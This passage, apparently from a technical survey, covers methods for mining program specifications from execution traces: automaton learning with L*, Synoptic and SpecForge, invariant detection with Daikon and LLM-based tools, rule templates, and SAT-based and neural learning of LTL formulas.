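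The version of L\* in Fisman's survey starts learning the file rule with a table that has a single column, for the empty ending. The empty trace, ⟨open⟩, ⟨read⟩ and ⟨close⟩ are all incorrect, so every row is 0 and L\* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. If the teacher answers with the counterexample ⟨open, close⟩, L\* finds the point in it where the automaton goes wrong and adds the rest of the trace, `close`, as a new column. The rows for "open" and "open, close" now differ from the empty trace's row and from each other, which gives three states.

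The second automaton treats a `read` before the `open` as if nothing had happened, so it accepts ⟨read, open, close⟩. When the teacher returns that trace, L\* adds the column "open, close", and a fourth state appears:

| Beginning | Empty ending | close | open, close | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | *idle* |
| open | 0 | 1 | 0 | *in use* |
| open, close | 1 | 0 | 0 | *done* |
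| read | 0 | 0 | 0 | error |

A trace that has reached the error state is rejected however it continues. (The three-state automaton in the first section left this state out and had no arrow for a forbidden event.) The third proposal is correct, so the run ends after three equivalence queries and 31 different membership queries, many of them about traces such as ⟨close, close⟩ that an ordinary log would never contain.

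Angluin's original version adds each counterexample and all its prefixes as rows. Two equal rows can then behave differently after the same next event, so the algorithm needs a second test, for *consistency*. *Learning Automata* (Smofsky and Panangaden, 2024) gives pseudocode for this test.

For a target with $n$ states and $k$ event types, Fisman's version needs at most $n$ equivalence queries, and its table has at most $n + kn$ rows and $n$ columns. The table for a protocol with 100 states and 50 event types could therefore have up to 510,000 cells. If each cell required a one-second run of a program, filling the table would take about six days. Using both types of query is still much better than using one, since Angluin proved that neither type alone allows learning in polynomial time.

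Equivalence queries are harder to answer in practice than membership queries. Engineers usually run many tests comparing the proposed automaton with the real system instead, and accept that the result is only probably and approximately correct. Fisman cites applications to bank card protocols, smart card readers, network protocols, botnets and legacy software. In these applications, a membership query means feeding inputs to the system and observing the outputs. The learned machine therefore describes what the implementation does, and engineers look for faults by comparing it with a written specification or another implementation. *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* (2020) points out that large systems often have no suitable teacher.

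### Splitting states instead of merging them

Synoptic, which Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Existing Instrumentation to Automatically Infer Invariant-Constrained Models* (2011), starts with a coarse model and splits its states, rather than starting with a detailed model and merging states as k-tails does. They designed it for developers who have logs but no training in formal methods. The developer writes a few patterns for parsing the log, and Synoptic then looks for three kinds of rule that hold in every trace: *a* is always followed by *b* at some later point, *a* is never followed by *b* at any later point, and *a* always precedes *b*.

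Synoptic starts with a model that has one state per event type, which makes it very permissive. A model checker tests this model against the mined rules. If some path through the model breaks a rule, Synoptic finds the state where the path departs from every real trace and splits that state. It repeats this until all the rules hold. It then merges states with the same event type wherever this breaks no rule, since some of the earlier splits may have been unnecessary.

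The running example is an online shop whose log has 12 lines from three customers. One used a valid coupon and another an invalid one, and no customer used both. The log therefore supports the rule that a valid coupon is never followed by an invalid one. The initial model violates this rule because both customers pass through a single "check-out" state, so a path can combine one customer's steps before check-out with the other's steps after it. Synoptic splits check-out into two states, one for visits that come immediately after a price reduction and one for the rest. In the finished model, a developer can easily see that an invalid coupon still leads to a lower price, which is a bug.

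Beschastnikh and colleagues proved that the final model satisfies every rule of the three kinds that is true of the log, and no others. This guarantees only that the model agrees with the log, and a small log can satisfy many rules by accident. The 12 lines yield 27 rules. The coupon rule looks like an accident, since a shop has no obvious reason to stop a customer from trying a bad coupon after a good one.

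A developer of reverse traceroute, a system that finds the route internet traffic takes back to its source, tried Synoptic. He spent 15 minutes adding 16 lines of logging code. Synoptic took 11.5 minutes to build a model from 900,000 events, and he found a new and important bug within two minutes of seeing it. He had believed that every measurement ended when it reached one of two methods, but the model showed some continuing. In a university course, 18 groups of students used Synoptic on their own code, and three of the groups found bugs.

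These reports describe the models as useful but do not measure their accuracy. The bugs were also found differently from those in the X11 experiment. Synoptic included the faulty behaviour in its model, and the developer recognised it as faulty because he knew what the system should do.

Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues later found, in *Unifying FSM-Inference Algorithms through Declarative Specification* (2013), that Synoptic also enforces a property that its users can't see or switch off. This property allows one event to immediately follow another only if it did so somewhere in the log. They proposed describing each miner by the properties it enforces, representing each property as a small automaton, and intersecting these automata to get the final model. Users can then delete a property they think is an accident of the log.

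### Combining several miners

In *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions*, Le, Le and colleagues present SpecForge, which applies a similar idea to the output of existing miners. It first runs seven miners on the same traces. A model checker then tests each resulting automaton against six types of simple ordering constraint, such as "*a* is never immediately followed by *b*", for every pair of events. By default, SpecForge keeps only the constraints that all seven automata satisfy. It turns each constraint into a small automaton and intersects these automata, so the final machine accepts exactly the traces that satisfy all the kept constraints.

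One test case was a Java class that splits text into pieces called tokens. A program using the class correctly can check repeatedly whether any tokens remain, and can stop early. The model from 2-tails (k-tails with $k = 2$) rejected any trace that repeated a method. Another miner, CONTRACTOR++, builds its states from conditions on variable values. Its model accepted traces that took two tokens in a row without checking, which can cause an error. SpecForge's combined model correctly classified all eight example traces, seven correct and one wrong.

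The full evaluation covered 13 library classes, using traces from 10 programs. Le and colleagues took reference automata from earlier studies, corrected them against the documentation, and compared them with the mined ones by generating traces from both. *Precision* is the share of traces from the mined automaton that the reference accepts. *Recall* is the share of traces from the reference that the mined automaton accepts. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. The averages over the 13 classes were:

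| Miner | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-tails, $k = 1$ | 92.26% | 17.38% | 27.22% |
| k-tails, $k = 2$ | 93.58% | 14.08% | 23.44% |
| CONTRACTOR++ | 95.59% | 49.17% | 56.45% |
| SpecForge | 90.57% | 54.58% | 64.21% |

SpecForge beats the best single miner by 7.76 percentage points, or 13.75% in relative terms. All four have high precision and much lower recall. k-tails rejected more than four fifths of correct behaviour, the same kind of error as rejecting ⟨open, close⟩ in the file example. A verifier using such a machine would raise many false alarms. Gaps in the logs explain only part of the low recall, because Le and colleagues had already removed from the reference automata any states and edges that the traces never reached.

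F-measures also vary widely between classes, which the averages do not show. CONTRACTOR++ matched the reference perfectly on two classes but had an F-measure of 0.44% on the class for network sockets. SpecForge's scores varied less, from 39.13% to 90.59%.

SpecForge's accuracy depends heavily on how it selects constraints. Keeping every constraint that any of the seven automata satisfied, instead of only the shared ones, cut the F-measure to 15.40%, because the result included every miner's accidental restrictions. Using three of the six constraint types raised the F-measure to 72.82%, but Le and colleagues found that setting by trying combinations on the same 13 classes, so it may not generalize to other classes.

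### Message flows on a chip

The methods so far assume that a log can be split into individual traces. This is difficult for a modern chip, where processors, caches and memory exchange messages at the same time. *AutoFlows++* (Nadimi and Zheng, 2026) mines *message flows*, the sequences of messages that each carry out one operation, such as reading from memory.

Suppose processor A sends read requests to the cache as message 1 and receives replies as message 2. Processor B uses messages 3 and 4 in the same way. If the cache doesn't hold the data, it asks memory with message 5 and gets a reply with message 6. A read by processor A is therefore either (1, 2) or (1, 5, 6, 2). A log of four overlapping reads might be

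$$(1, 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 1, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4),$$

and nothing in it indicates which processor's request caused the first message 5.

AutoFlows++ first examines the messages between each pair of components. The messages between processor A and the cache are 1, 2, 1, 2, so it pairs 1 with 2. The same step pairs 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The tool scores each pair by how often the first message is followed by the second and how often the second is preceded by the first.

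The next stage joins messages into longer candidate flows, on the principle that a component can send a message in response to one it has received. It ranks the flows by the strength of their links, the number of pairs confirmed in the first stage, and the distance between messages in the log. The ranking is not reliable by itself. In this example, it puts (1, 5, 6, 4), in which processor A sends the request but processor B receives the response, ahead of the genuine flow (1, 2).

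The last stage uses the positions of messages to correct such errors. The first message 1 pairs with the first message 2, and the memory's reply, message 6, comes later. Processor A's first read can't have gone to memory, so it must be (1, 2), and the first message 5 belongs to processor B. Continuing in this way, AutoFlows++ recovers all four reads. Its predecessor, AutoFlows, could account for at most 66% of the messages in the same log.

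Nadimi and Zheng report an *acceptance ratio*, the share of messages that the mined flows account for. On three sets of artificial traces, their method's ratio was between 98.62% and 99.51%, compared with about 90% for AutoFlows. On traces from the computer hardware simulator GEM5, it ranged from 92.15% to 98.91%. The lowest figure came from a trace of a simulated Linux start-up, which had about 8.4 billion messages and took 32 minutes to process. AutoFlows took 9 hours and 46 minutes on the same trace and reached 90.04%.

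The acceptance ratio isn't comparable with SpecForge's precision and recall. It measures how much of the log the flows cover, and a model with some false flows can still cover nearly all of it. The accuracy figures for the artificial traces are also acceptance ratios, even though the true flows behind those traces were known. For the GEM5 traces, Nadimi and Zheng compared some mined flows with the simulator's documentation. Two of those flows show how a cache discards unmodified data, a case the documentation leaves out.

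## Invariants and rule templates tested against traces

A miner that builds an automaton tries to describe all of a program's correct behaviour at once. Looking for many small rules that each cover one aspect is often easier. Somebody writes rule templates in advance, such as "*a* always precedes *b*" or "$x < y$", and the miner fills in the blanks in every possible way. It checks each candidate against the traces, discards those that the traces contradict, and ranks the rest. Synoptic finds its three kinds of ordering rule this way before it builds a model.

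The templates form a small grammar, which determines the hypothesis class. If the blanks take event names, the list of candidates is finite, so Gold's theorem does not apply. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) covers 110 papers and separates rules about a single moment from rules about the order of events, which may or may not include exact time distances. Rules about a single moment are called *invariants*, and the best-known tool for mining them is Daikon.

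### Daikon

An invariant is a condition that holds every time a program reaches a certain place in its code. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) call these places *program points*. They are usually the entry and exit of each procedure, and sometimes the start of a loop. Each time a run reaches a program point, their tool, Daikon, records the values of the variables there as one *sample*.

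Daikon's candidate invariants for a single number include a constant value, a range, being nonzero and a fixed remainder after division. For two numbers, they include comparisons such as $x < y$ and linear relationships $y = ax + b$. For three, they include $z = ax + by + c$ and functions such as the maximum. For sequences, they include the elements being in order and a number being a member. Daikon also adds *derived variables*, such as the length or sum of an array, and treats them like ordinary ones, so it can use the $x < y$ template to discover that an index is smaller than an array's length.

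Suppose the file program has a procedure for reading, where $x$ is the position at which the read starts and $y$ is the length of the file. Four calls give these samples at the procedure's entry:

| $x$ | $y$ | $x < y$ | $y = x + 4$ | $y \ge 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | true | true | true |
| 2 | 6 | true | true | true |
| 3 | 5 | true | false | true |
| 5 | 8 | true | not checked | true |

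Daikon gets the constants in $y = x + 4$ from the first two samples, which are enough to fix $a$ and $b$ in $y = ax + b$. The third sample does not fit the equation, so Daikon drops this candidate and never checks it again. Most false candidates fail early, so they add little to the running time. The other two candidates survive, although $y \ge 4$ may only reflect the shortest file in the tests.

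With so few samples, a survivor may be a coincidence. Daikon calculates how likely the pattern would be if the values were random, and reports it only if that probability is below a limit set by the user. For the candidate $x \ne 0$, it assumes that the values are spread evenly over a range of $r$ numbers that includes 0. The probability that $s$ samples all miss 0 is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^{s}.$$

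With $r = 10$ and a limit of 1%, Daikon needs 44 samples without a zero before it reports the rule. We can treat $x < y$ similarly if we simplify by assuming that either number is equally likely to be larger. The probability that $x < y$ holds by chance in all of four samples is then 1/16, or about 6%, which is too high for Daikon to report the rule. Seven samples would bring it below 1%. For a bound such as $y \ge 4$, Daikon checks whether the values stop abruptly at the bound or pile up there.

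Ernst and colleagues used a limit of 1% in the paper but recommend a much smaller one in practice, because a tool that checks millions of candidates could otherwise report thousands of coincidences. They also stress that the calculation doesn't give the probability that a rule holds on all inputs. If the program can start a read at the end of a file, where $x = y$, but no test does so, $x < y$ will pass no matter how many samples are checked.

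They first tried Daikon on programs from a textbook by David Gries, who had derived them from formal specifications. Daikon recovered every formally stated condition in two chapters. One program adds up the elements of an array $B$ of length $N$. From 100 random arrays, Daikon found that the result equals the sum of $B$, as the book states, and that $N$ equals the length of $B$, which the program requires but the book leaves out. It also reported that $N$ lies between 7 and 13, because all the test arrays had lengths in that range. Daikon no longer reported this rule when the researchers drew the lengths from a different distribution.

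A more realistic trial used `replace`, an uncommented 563-line C program that finds and replaces text matching a pattern. Two programmers had to add a new operator to its pattern language, and were given invariants that Daikon had inferred from 100 test cases chosen at random from 5,542. The programmers believed that a loop in one function ran on every call, so one index should always be strictly smaller than another. Daikon reported only "smaller than or equal". They looked up the runs where the two were equal and found that an index had gone past the end of a 100-element array, a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed despite all those tests. Another invariant, that two functions were always called equally often, showed that one branch of the code never ran in the 100 test cases.

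Most invariants stayed the same after the change, which suggested that the programmers hadn't disturbed the rest of the program. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that careful reading and debugging could have uncovered everything the programmers learned. The trial also had only one team and no comparison group, so it illustrates how invariants can help but doesn't measure how much.

### Templates for the order of events

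An invariant about one program point can't express the rule that a program must eventually close a file. For rules like this, miners use templates from verification practice. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They found that 92% were instances of a small set of patterns they had proposed earlier. The basic ones are:

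| Pattern | Meaning | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | *p* never happens | **G** ¬p |
| Existence | *p* happens at some point | **F** p |
| Universality | *p* is true throughout | **G** p |
| Response | every *p* is eventually followed by *q* | **G**(p → **F** q) |
| Precedence | *p* happens only after a *q* | **F** p → (¬p **U** q) |

Another pattern limits how often an event happens, and two more extend response and precedence to sequences of events. Each pattern also has a *scope*, which can be the whole run, the part before or after some event, or the part between two events. Scopes are useful because the formulas soon become hard to write. For example, a rule might allow an elevator to arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. In LTL, this rule takes a formula several lines long, with one "until" nested inside another.

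Dwyer and colleagues did the classification in their survey themselves, and the specifications came from people who already used verification tools. The survey is good evidence that a short list of templates covers most of the ordering rules such people write, but it doesn't measure how many of the rules that programs need would fit those templates.

### Support and confidence

The response pattern covers the rule "every request is eventually answered". Suppose a server's log contains four traces:

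1. ⟨request, answer, request, answer⟩
2. ⟨request, request, answer⟩
3. ⟨request, answer, request⟩
4. ⟨start, stop⟩

With four event types, there are 12 ways to fill the template with two different events. Trace 3 violates the request rule because its last request has no answer. A strict miner would discard the rule, but a more tolerant one counts how often it holds. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, define the *support potential* of a rule as the number of positions where it could fail, and its *support* as the number of those where it does not. *Confidence* is support divided by support potential. For three of the 12 candidates, the figures are:

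| Candidate | Support potential | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is eventually answered | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Every answer is eventually followed by a request | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Every start is eventually followed by a stop | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A confidence threshold of 80% keeps the request rule and removes the one about answers. The last rule has perfect confidence but rests on a single occurrence, so miners usually set a threshold for support too. Trace 4 contains no requests, so it satisfies the request rule only *vacuously* and adds nothing to its support. We can't tell from these numbers whether the missing answer in trace 3 was a bug or the log ended too early.

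Definitions of support vary between tools. In *Software Specification Discovery*, Lo and Khoo count the traces in which the first part of a rule occurs, so the request rule has a support of 3.

### Perracotta and imperfect traces

In trace 2, one answer satisfies the response pattern for two requests. The pattern is too lenient for a lock, which a program must release before acquiring it again. *Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues, 2006) used a stricter template, the regular expression $(PS)^*$, in which two events $P$ and $S$ alternate, starting with $P$.

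A single forgotten release breaks strict alternation, and large programs nearly always have a few. Perracotta therefore cuts each trace into pieces of one or more $P$s followed by one or more $S$s, and computes the satisfaction rate, which is the share of pieces that are exactly $PS$. If $P$ is a request and $S$ an answer, the log above gives the pieces $PS$, $PS$, $PPS$, $PS$ and an unfinished $P$. Three of the five are exactly $PS$, so the rate is 60%. Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at 90% in their larger experiments.

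Perracotta checks all pairs of event types in one pass by keeping a table with a small state machine for each ordered pair. Each new event affects only the machines in its own row and column, so the running time is proportional to $nL$ for $n$ event types and a trace of length $L$.

Yang and colleagues tested Perracotta on the Windows Vista kernel. They recorded 17 traces, containing 5.8 million events, while running ordinary applications such as Windows Media Player. The tool processed the traces in 14 minutes and found 7,611 rules above the cutoff, too many to read. Two heuristics shortened the list. One removed rules in which the first function calls the second, directly or through other functions, because the order is obvious from the code. The other kept only pairs of functions with similar names, such as `ExAcquireFastMutex` and `ExReleaseFastMutex`. This left 142 rules, and the researchers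 judged 56 of them useful. Because they could not check the full original list, nobody knows how many useful rules the heuristics removed.

Perracotta found four of 16 rules that Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks. Seven of the others involved events that never occurred in the traces, so more traces could have helped. The remaining five did not fit the template, so more traces could not have helped Perracotta find them.

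The most convincing result came from giving ten of the mined rules to a verifier, which found a path in the NTFS file system where the code acquired a lock twice without releasing it. This could freeze the computer, and the Windows developers confirmed and fixed the bug. Finding it still took human work, as analyzing the verifier's output for one rule took about a day.

### Templates written by the user

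Lemieux and Beschastnikh's tool, Texada, accepts any LTL formula with variables in place of events. It substitutes every combination of different events from the log and returns the versions that hold. Users who don't know LTL can choose from 67 ready-made templates, including those of Dwyer and colleagues, Perracotta and Synoptic.

In one example, Lemieux and Beschastnikh investigated 87 traces of a program that uses a *stack*, a data structure in which a push adds an item and a pop removes the latest one. They asked which events always precede a pop and found that push was not among them. When they reversed the question, they found that a pop always came before any push, which looks like a mistake. They also found that a check for an empty stack immediately follows every pop, so the program probably guards against popping from an empty stack. Each query took less than a tenth of a second.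 The investigation worked because they knew what to ask, and they note that it can be hard to tell correct invariants from incorrect ones.

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of variables in a template. Texada took 59 seconds for Synoptic's templates, which have two variables, on a log of 20 traces with 10,000 events each and 980 event types. Each of these templates has about 959,000 combinations to consider, and a template with three variables would have 938 million.

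Lo and Khoo avoid listing all the combinations. Their rules have the form "whenever one series of events occurs, another series eventually follows", with no fixed length for either. Extending a series can't make it occur in more traces, so once a series is too rare, a miner can skip all its extensions. Lo and Khoo used this and similar pruning to mine a rule from JBoss, a Java application server, in which two events that look up login settings lead to a series of ten that carry out the login.

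### Rules outside the grammar

A miner cannot find a rule that none of its templates can express, however many traces it has. Perracotta missed the five driver rules for this reason. Ernst and colleagues deliberately left out of Daikon both linear relationships among four variables and the conditions that define a red-black tree, a common data structure. Each new template makes a miner slower and produces more coincidences to filter out. Users can add their own templates to Daikon or Texada, but they need some idea of the rule first.

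Language models can propose candidate invariants without a fixed grammar. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes Oca, a tool that asks a model for up to five invariants at the entry and exit of each method in a Java program. The model receives the method's code and a description of its class. Oca discards candidates that are malformed or trivially true, inserts the rest into the program and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a candidate if the tests evaluate it at least once and never make it false.

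One method in Spring, a Java framework, converts a collection of items to a requested type. Oca found the rule that the method returns the collection unchanged if its type is already suitable. Daikon's templates can't express this rule because it calls a method defined in Spring. Daikon reported only that one field stayed the same.

The filtering is harder because a proposed invariant can call any method, so checking it may change the program's data or never finish. Oca stops runs that hang and disables the candidate responsible. If a test that used to pass now fails, Oca repeats the run with different subsets of the candidates until it has found the ones responsible. A side effect that no test detects can still distort the results.

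Arvan and colleagues compared Oca, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, with Daikon on open-source Java projects:

| | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Reported invariants that call a project-specific method | 28% | 0% |
| False positives in a sample checked by hand | 18% | 76% |
| Real bugs exposed, out of 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Running time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |

A false positive here is an invariant that holds in the tests but not in general. Arvan and colleagues looked for bugs by using the invariants in property-based testing, which generates many inputs and checks whether a property holds for each. The bugs came from only five projects, because Daikon's tracing tool timed out or crashed on 11 of the 16 candidates. The projects are also well known, so their code was probably in the model's training data, and Oca may perform worse on private code.

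Traces play a smaller role in Oca than in Daikon. Daikon calculates constants such as the 4 in $y = x + 4$ from the samples, whereas Oca generates candidate invariants from the code and uses the test runs only to reject them. Arvan and colleagues also tried giving the model recorded inputs and outputs. Fewer invariants survived than with the class description (18,804 compared with 20,518), and the model sometimes proposed rules that merely described the recorded values.

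A language model can also use evidence about what the program is supposed to do. *SemLoc* (2026) uses this approach to find faulty lines. A language model proposes rules, and the system checks them during test runs and uses the violations to rank suspicious lines. With an average of 3.4 rules per program, it ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs. The same procedure with Daikon's invariants, 78.0 per program, ranked it first in 3.8%. The model had an advantage because it received the failing tests and could work out what the code should compute, while Daikon generalised from the passing runs. Adding Daikon's invariants to the model's rules made the ranking worse because they produced violations far from the fault.

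If the model reads the program's code, it may mistake a bug for intended behaviour. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) describes a system that prompts the model with test code and observations from runs, but not the program's code. The system uses the program only to validate the rules the model proposes. This prevents the model from copying a bug from the code, but validation can still reject a correct rule if the program violates it.

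Daikon omits an invariant that its templates cover only if a sample refuted it, there was too little evidence for it, or another reported invariant made it redundant. Oca, however, may omit one simply because the language model that proposes its candidates never suggested it. Most of the methods that Neider and Roy survey search all LTL formulas in order of size, without templates or a model's suggestions.

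## Finding temporal logic formulas that separate good traces from bad

Without templates, a miner can choose from infinitely many formulas, and many of them will fit any given set of traces. One solution is to label the traces as good or bad and look for the smallest formula that separates them. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) presented what they believed was the first method to do this for all LTL formulas.

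### The smallest consistent formula

The input is again a finite set $P$ of positive traces and a finite set $N$ of negative ones, with no trace in both. A formula that classifies all of them correctly is *consistent*. Its *size* is the number of distinct subformulas. For example, open ∧ **F** close has size 4, since its subformulas are open, close, **F** close and the whole formula. The task is to find a smallest consistent formula. The learning is *passive* because the learner, unlike L\*, cannot query further traces.

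For the file program, let $P$ hold ⟨open, close⟩ and ⟨open, read, close⟩, and let $N$ hold ⟨open, read⟩ and ⟨read, open, close⟩.

The problem is trivial if size does not matter. Take the positive trace ⟨open, close⟩. It first differs from ⟨open, read⟩ at position 1, where only the positive trace satisfies **X** close, and from ⟨read, open, close⟩ at position 0, where only the positive trace has an `open`. The formula open ∧ **X** close therefore excludes both negative traces. The same steps give open ∧ **X X** close for the other positive trace, and joining the two with "or" gives a consistent formula:

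$$(\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \vee (\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{close}).$$

This works for any sample, but the resulting formula only lists differences between the traces. Here the formula requires a `close` at position 1 or 2, so it rejects ⟨open, read, read, close⟩. Neider and Gavran look for the smallest formula to avoid this kind of overfitting and to make the result easier for people to understand.

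### Searching with a SAT solver

A *SAT solver* takes a propositional formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or reports that there are none. The problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. For each size $n$, Neider and Gavran construct a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size $n$ is consistent with the sample. They try $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ until the solver finds a solution, so the resulting LTL formula is as small as possible. The search always ends because the trivial formula is consistent with the sample.

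The unknown LTL formula is represented by a graph with one numbered node per subformula. Node $n$ stands for the whole formula, and a node's children always have lower numbers than the node itself. The solver has to fill in three groups of variables:

- $x_{i,\lambda}$ is true if node $i$ has the label $\lambda$, which is an event name or an operator.
- $l_{i,j}$ and $r_{i,j}$ are true if node $j$ is the left or right child of node $i$.
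- $y^{u}_{i,t}$ is true if the subformula at node $i$ is true at position $t$ of trace $u$.

Some constraints ensure that the graph represents a real formula. For example, every node must have exactly one label, and node 1 must be an event name. Others encode the meaning of each operator. If node $i$ has the label **F** and its child is node $j$, then for every position $t$ of a trace $u$ with $m$ events,

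$$y^{u}_{i,t} \leftrightarrow y^{u}_{j,t} \vee y^{u}_{j,t+1} \vee \dots \vee y^{u}_{j,m-1}.$$

The last constraints bring in the labels: $y^{u}_{n,0}$ must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one. (Neider and Gavran present the method for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, and this is the version for finite traces.)

In the file example, a formula of size 1 is a single event name. The negative trace ⟨open, read⟩ satisfies open, and the positive traces violate read and close, so the solver finds no solution. At size 2, **F** close is correct for three of the traces, but ⟨read, open, close⟩ satisfies it too. No other formula of size 2 is consistent, and neither is any formula of size 3. At size 4 the solver can find open ∧ **F** close, with these values for the $y$ variables at successive positions:

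| Node | ⟨open, close⟩ | ⟨open, read, close⟩ | ⟨open, read⟩ | ⟨read, open, close⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: open | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 2: close | 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 3: **F** (node 2) | 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 4: node 1 ∧ node 3 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 1 0 |

The first value in each cell of the bottom row is the verdict on the trace, and all four match the labels.

The solver could also have returned **X**(read **U** close), another consistent formula of size 4. The two formulas differ on ⟨read, close⟩, which satisfies only **X**(read **U** close). Neider and Gavran do not rank formulas of the same minimal size, but their method can list more consistent formulas for a person to choose from. Neither formula fully captures the file rule, because both allow a `read` after the `close`. Ruling that out would take another negative trace.

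The labels can mean something other than "good" and "bad". Neider and Gavran also tried to explain an inconsistency in the leader election protocol of Zookeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems. They labelled 20 runs in which nodes had committed to different leaders as positive and 20 consistent runs as negative, so that the formula would describe what distinguished the inconsistent runs.

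### Why the search is hard

Bordais, Neider and Roy proved in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* that deciding whether a consistent formula of a given size exists is NP-complete if the formula can contain any number of binary operators such as "and", "or" or "until". Most of their proofs start from the *hitting set* problem, which is to choose at most $k$ numbers so that each of several given sets contains at least one of them. For the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4} with $k = 2$, the numbers 1 and 4 work.

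The reduction turns the hitting set problem into a learning problem by representing each set as a positive trace in which the same propositions hold at every position. Proposition $a_j$ means that the number $j$ is in the set, and $b_j$ means that it is not. The only negative trace represents the empty set. The formula $a_1 \vee a_4$, which has size 3, is then consistent because 1 and 4 form a hitting set. A consistent formula of size at most $2k - 1$ exists exactly when $k$ numbers are enough to hit every set. An efficient algorithm for finding small formulas would therefore solve the hitting set problem efficiently. Nothing in these traces changes over time, so the learning problem is hard even when it only requires choosing the right propositions.

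The problem becomes much easier if formulas can contain only a fixed number of operators like "and" and "or", and no binary temporal operators like "until". Bordais and colleagues showed that an algorithm can then solve it in logarithmic space, and therefore in polynomial time. This is possible because chains of temporal operators can be simplified. On infinite traces, for example, **F G F** φ means the same as **G F** φ, and every **X** can move to the front. A formula without binary operators is therefore equivalent to some number of **X**s, followed by at most two of **F** and **G**, followed by a proposition or its negation. There are few such formulas, so an algorithm can check them all.

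### Faster searches with weaker guarantees

Neider and Gavran's SAT-based learner often timed out on the larger of their 192 synthetic samples. They developed a faster version that runs the SAT search on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests. With its default settings, this version finished on every sample. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones, although about 70% were the same size.

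Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, give up both minimality and the "until" operator. Their tool, Scarlet, starts with *directed formulas*, which require certain propositions to occur in a fixed order. Neider and Roy give the example of a positive trace ⟨p, p, q, p, r, p⟩ and a negative trace ⟨p, p, r, p, q⟩. Both contain a *q* and an *r*, but only the positive trace satisfies

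$$\mathbf{F}(q \wedge \mathbf{F}\,r),$$

which requires an *r* after a *q*. Scarlet extracts such patterns from the traces, shortest first, along with matching patterns for **G**.

If no single pattern separates the sample, Scarlet combines several. Suppose a robot must collect waste from an office and then empty it into a container, without crossing a wet area. One negative trace visits the container before the office, and two others cross the wet area. The pattern "office, then container" excludes the first, and **G** ¬wet excludes the other two, so joining the two formulas with "and" gives one that is consistent with the sample. To find such combinations quickly, Scarlet scores its formulas by how well they separate the traces and tries combining each one with the five best.

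Any formula Scarlet returns is consistent, but it may not be the smallest. Scarlet is an *anytime* algorithm, so it keeps the best formula found so far and continues to look for a smaller one. Raha and colleagues compared it with Neider and Gavran's SAT-based tool on 256 samples of 50 to 2,000 traces, with a limit of 15 minutes per sample and "until" disabled in both tools. Scarlet timed out on 13 samples and the SAT-based tool on 85. On the 170 samples that these two tools and a third all finished, Scarlet's formula was larger than the others' on only 20.

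Scarlet's speed depends heavily on the formula it has to find. It could handle up to 50,000 traces when the target was "visit three regions in any order", but fewer than 6,000 when the order was fixed. A fixed order needs one long directed formula, while "any order" combines three very short ones. Running time grew almost exponentially with formula size, as expected, since the number of possible formulas grows about sevenfold with each additional symbol.

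*LTL learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) uses graphics processors, which carry out many simple operations in parallel. Its algorithm stores a formula's truth values on a trace as a row of bits, one per position. For the trace ⟨open, read, read, close⟩, the row for close is 0001. Shifting it one place to the left gives 0010, the row for **X** close. Combining the two rows with "or" gives 0011. Shifting that by two places and combining again gives 1111, the row for **F** close. Two shifts are enough for a trace with four positions, and six are enough for one with 64.

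The program builds larger formulas from smaller ones and keeps at most one formula for each pattern of bits. To save memory, it compares compressed patterns, so it sometimes wrongly discards a new formula as a duplicate. It also splits large samples into pieces and joins the resulting formulas with "and" and "or". Either shortcut can cause it to miss the smallest formula, but the result is always consistent with the sample.

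Valizadeh and colleagues report that their program handles at least 2,048 times as many traces as earlier learners and is at least 46 times faster on average. Scarlet, the main learner they compare it with, is written in Python and ran on a CPU, so part of the gain comes from the hardware and the implementation.

Neural networks offer the weakest guarantee. A *graph neural network* can treat a trace as a chain of nodes that pass information to one another, just as the truth of **F** close at one position depends on later positions. Training adjusts the network's weits until it classifies the traces well, and a further step extracts a formula from the weights. In early work, this formula did not always match the network's behaviour. Wan et al. (2024), in *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding*, designed a network whose weights correspond one-to-one to a formula. They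 reported up to 7% better accuracy than earlier approaches, but the formula may still misclassify some training traces. Neider and Roy consider such networks most useful for large, noisy datasets.

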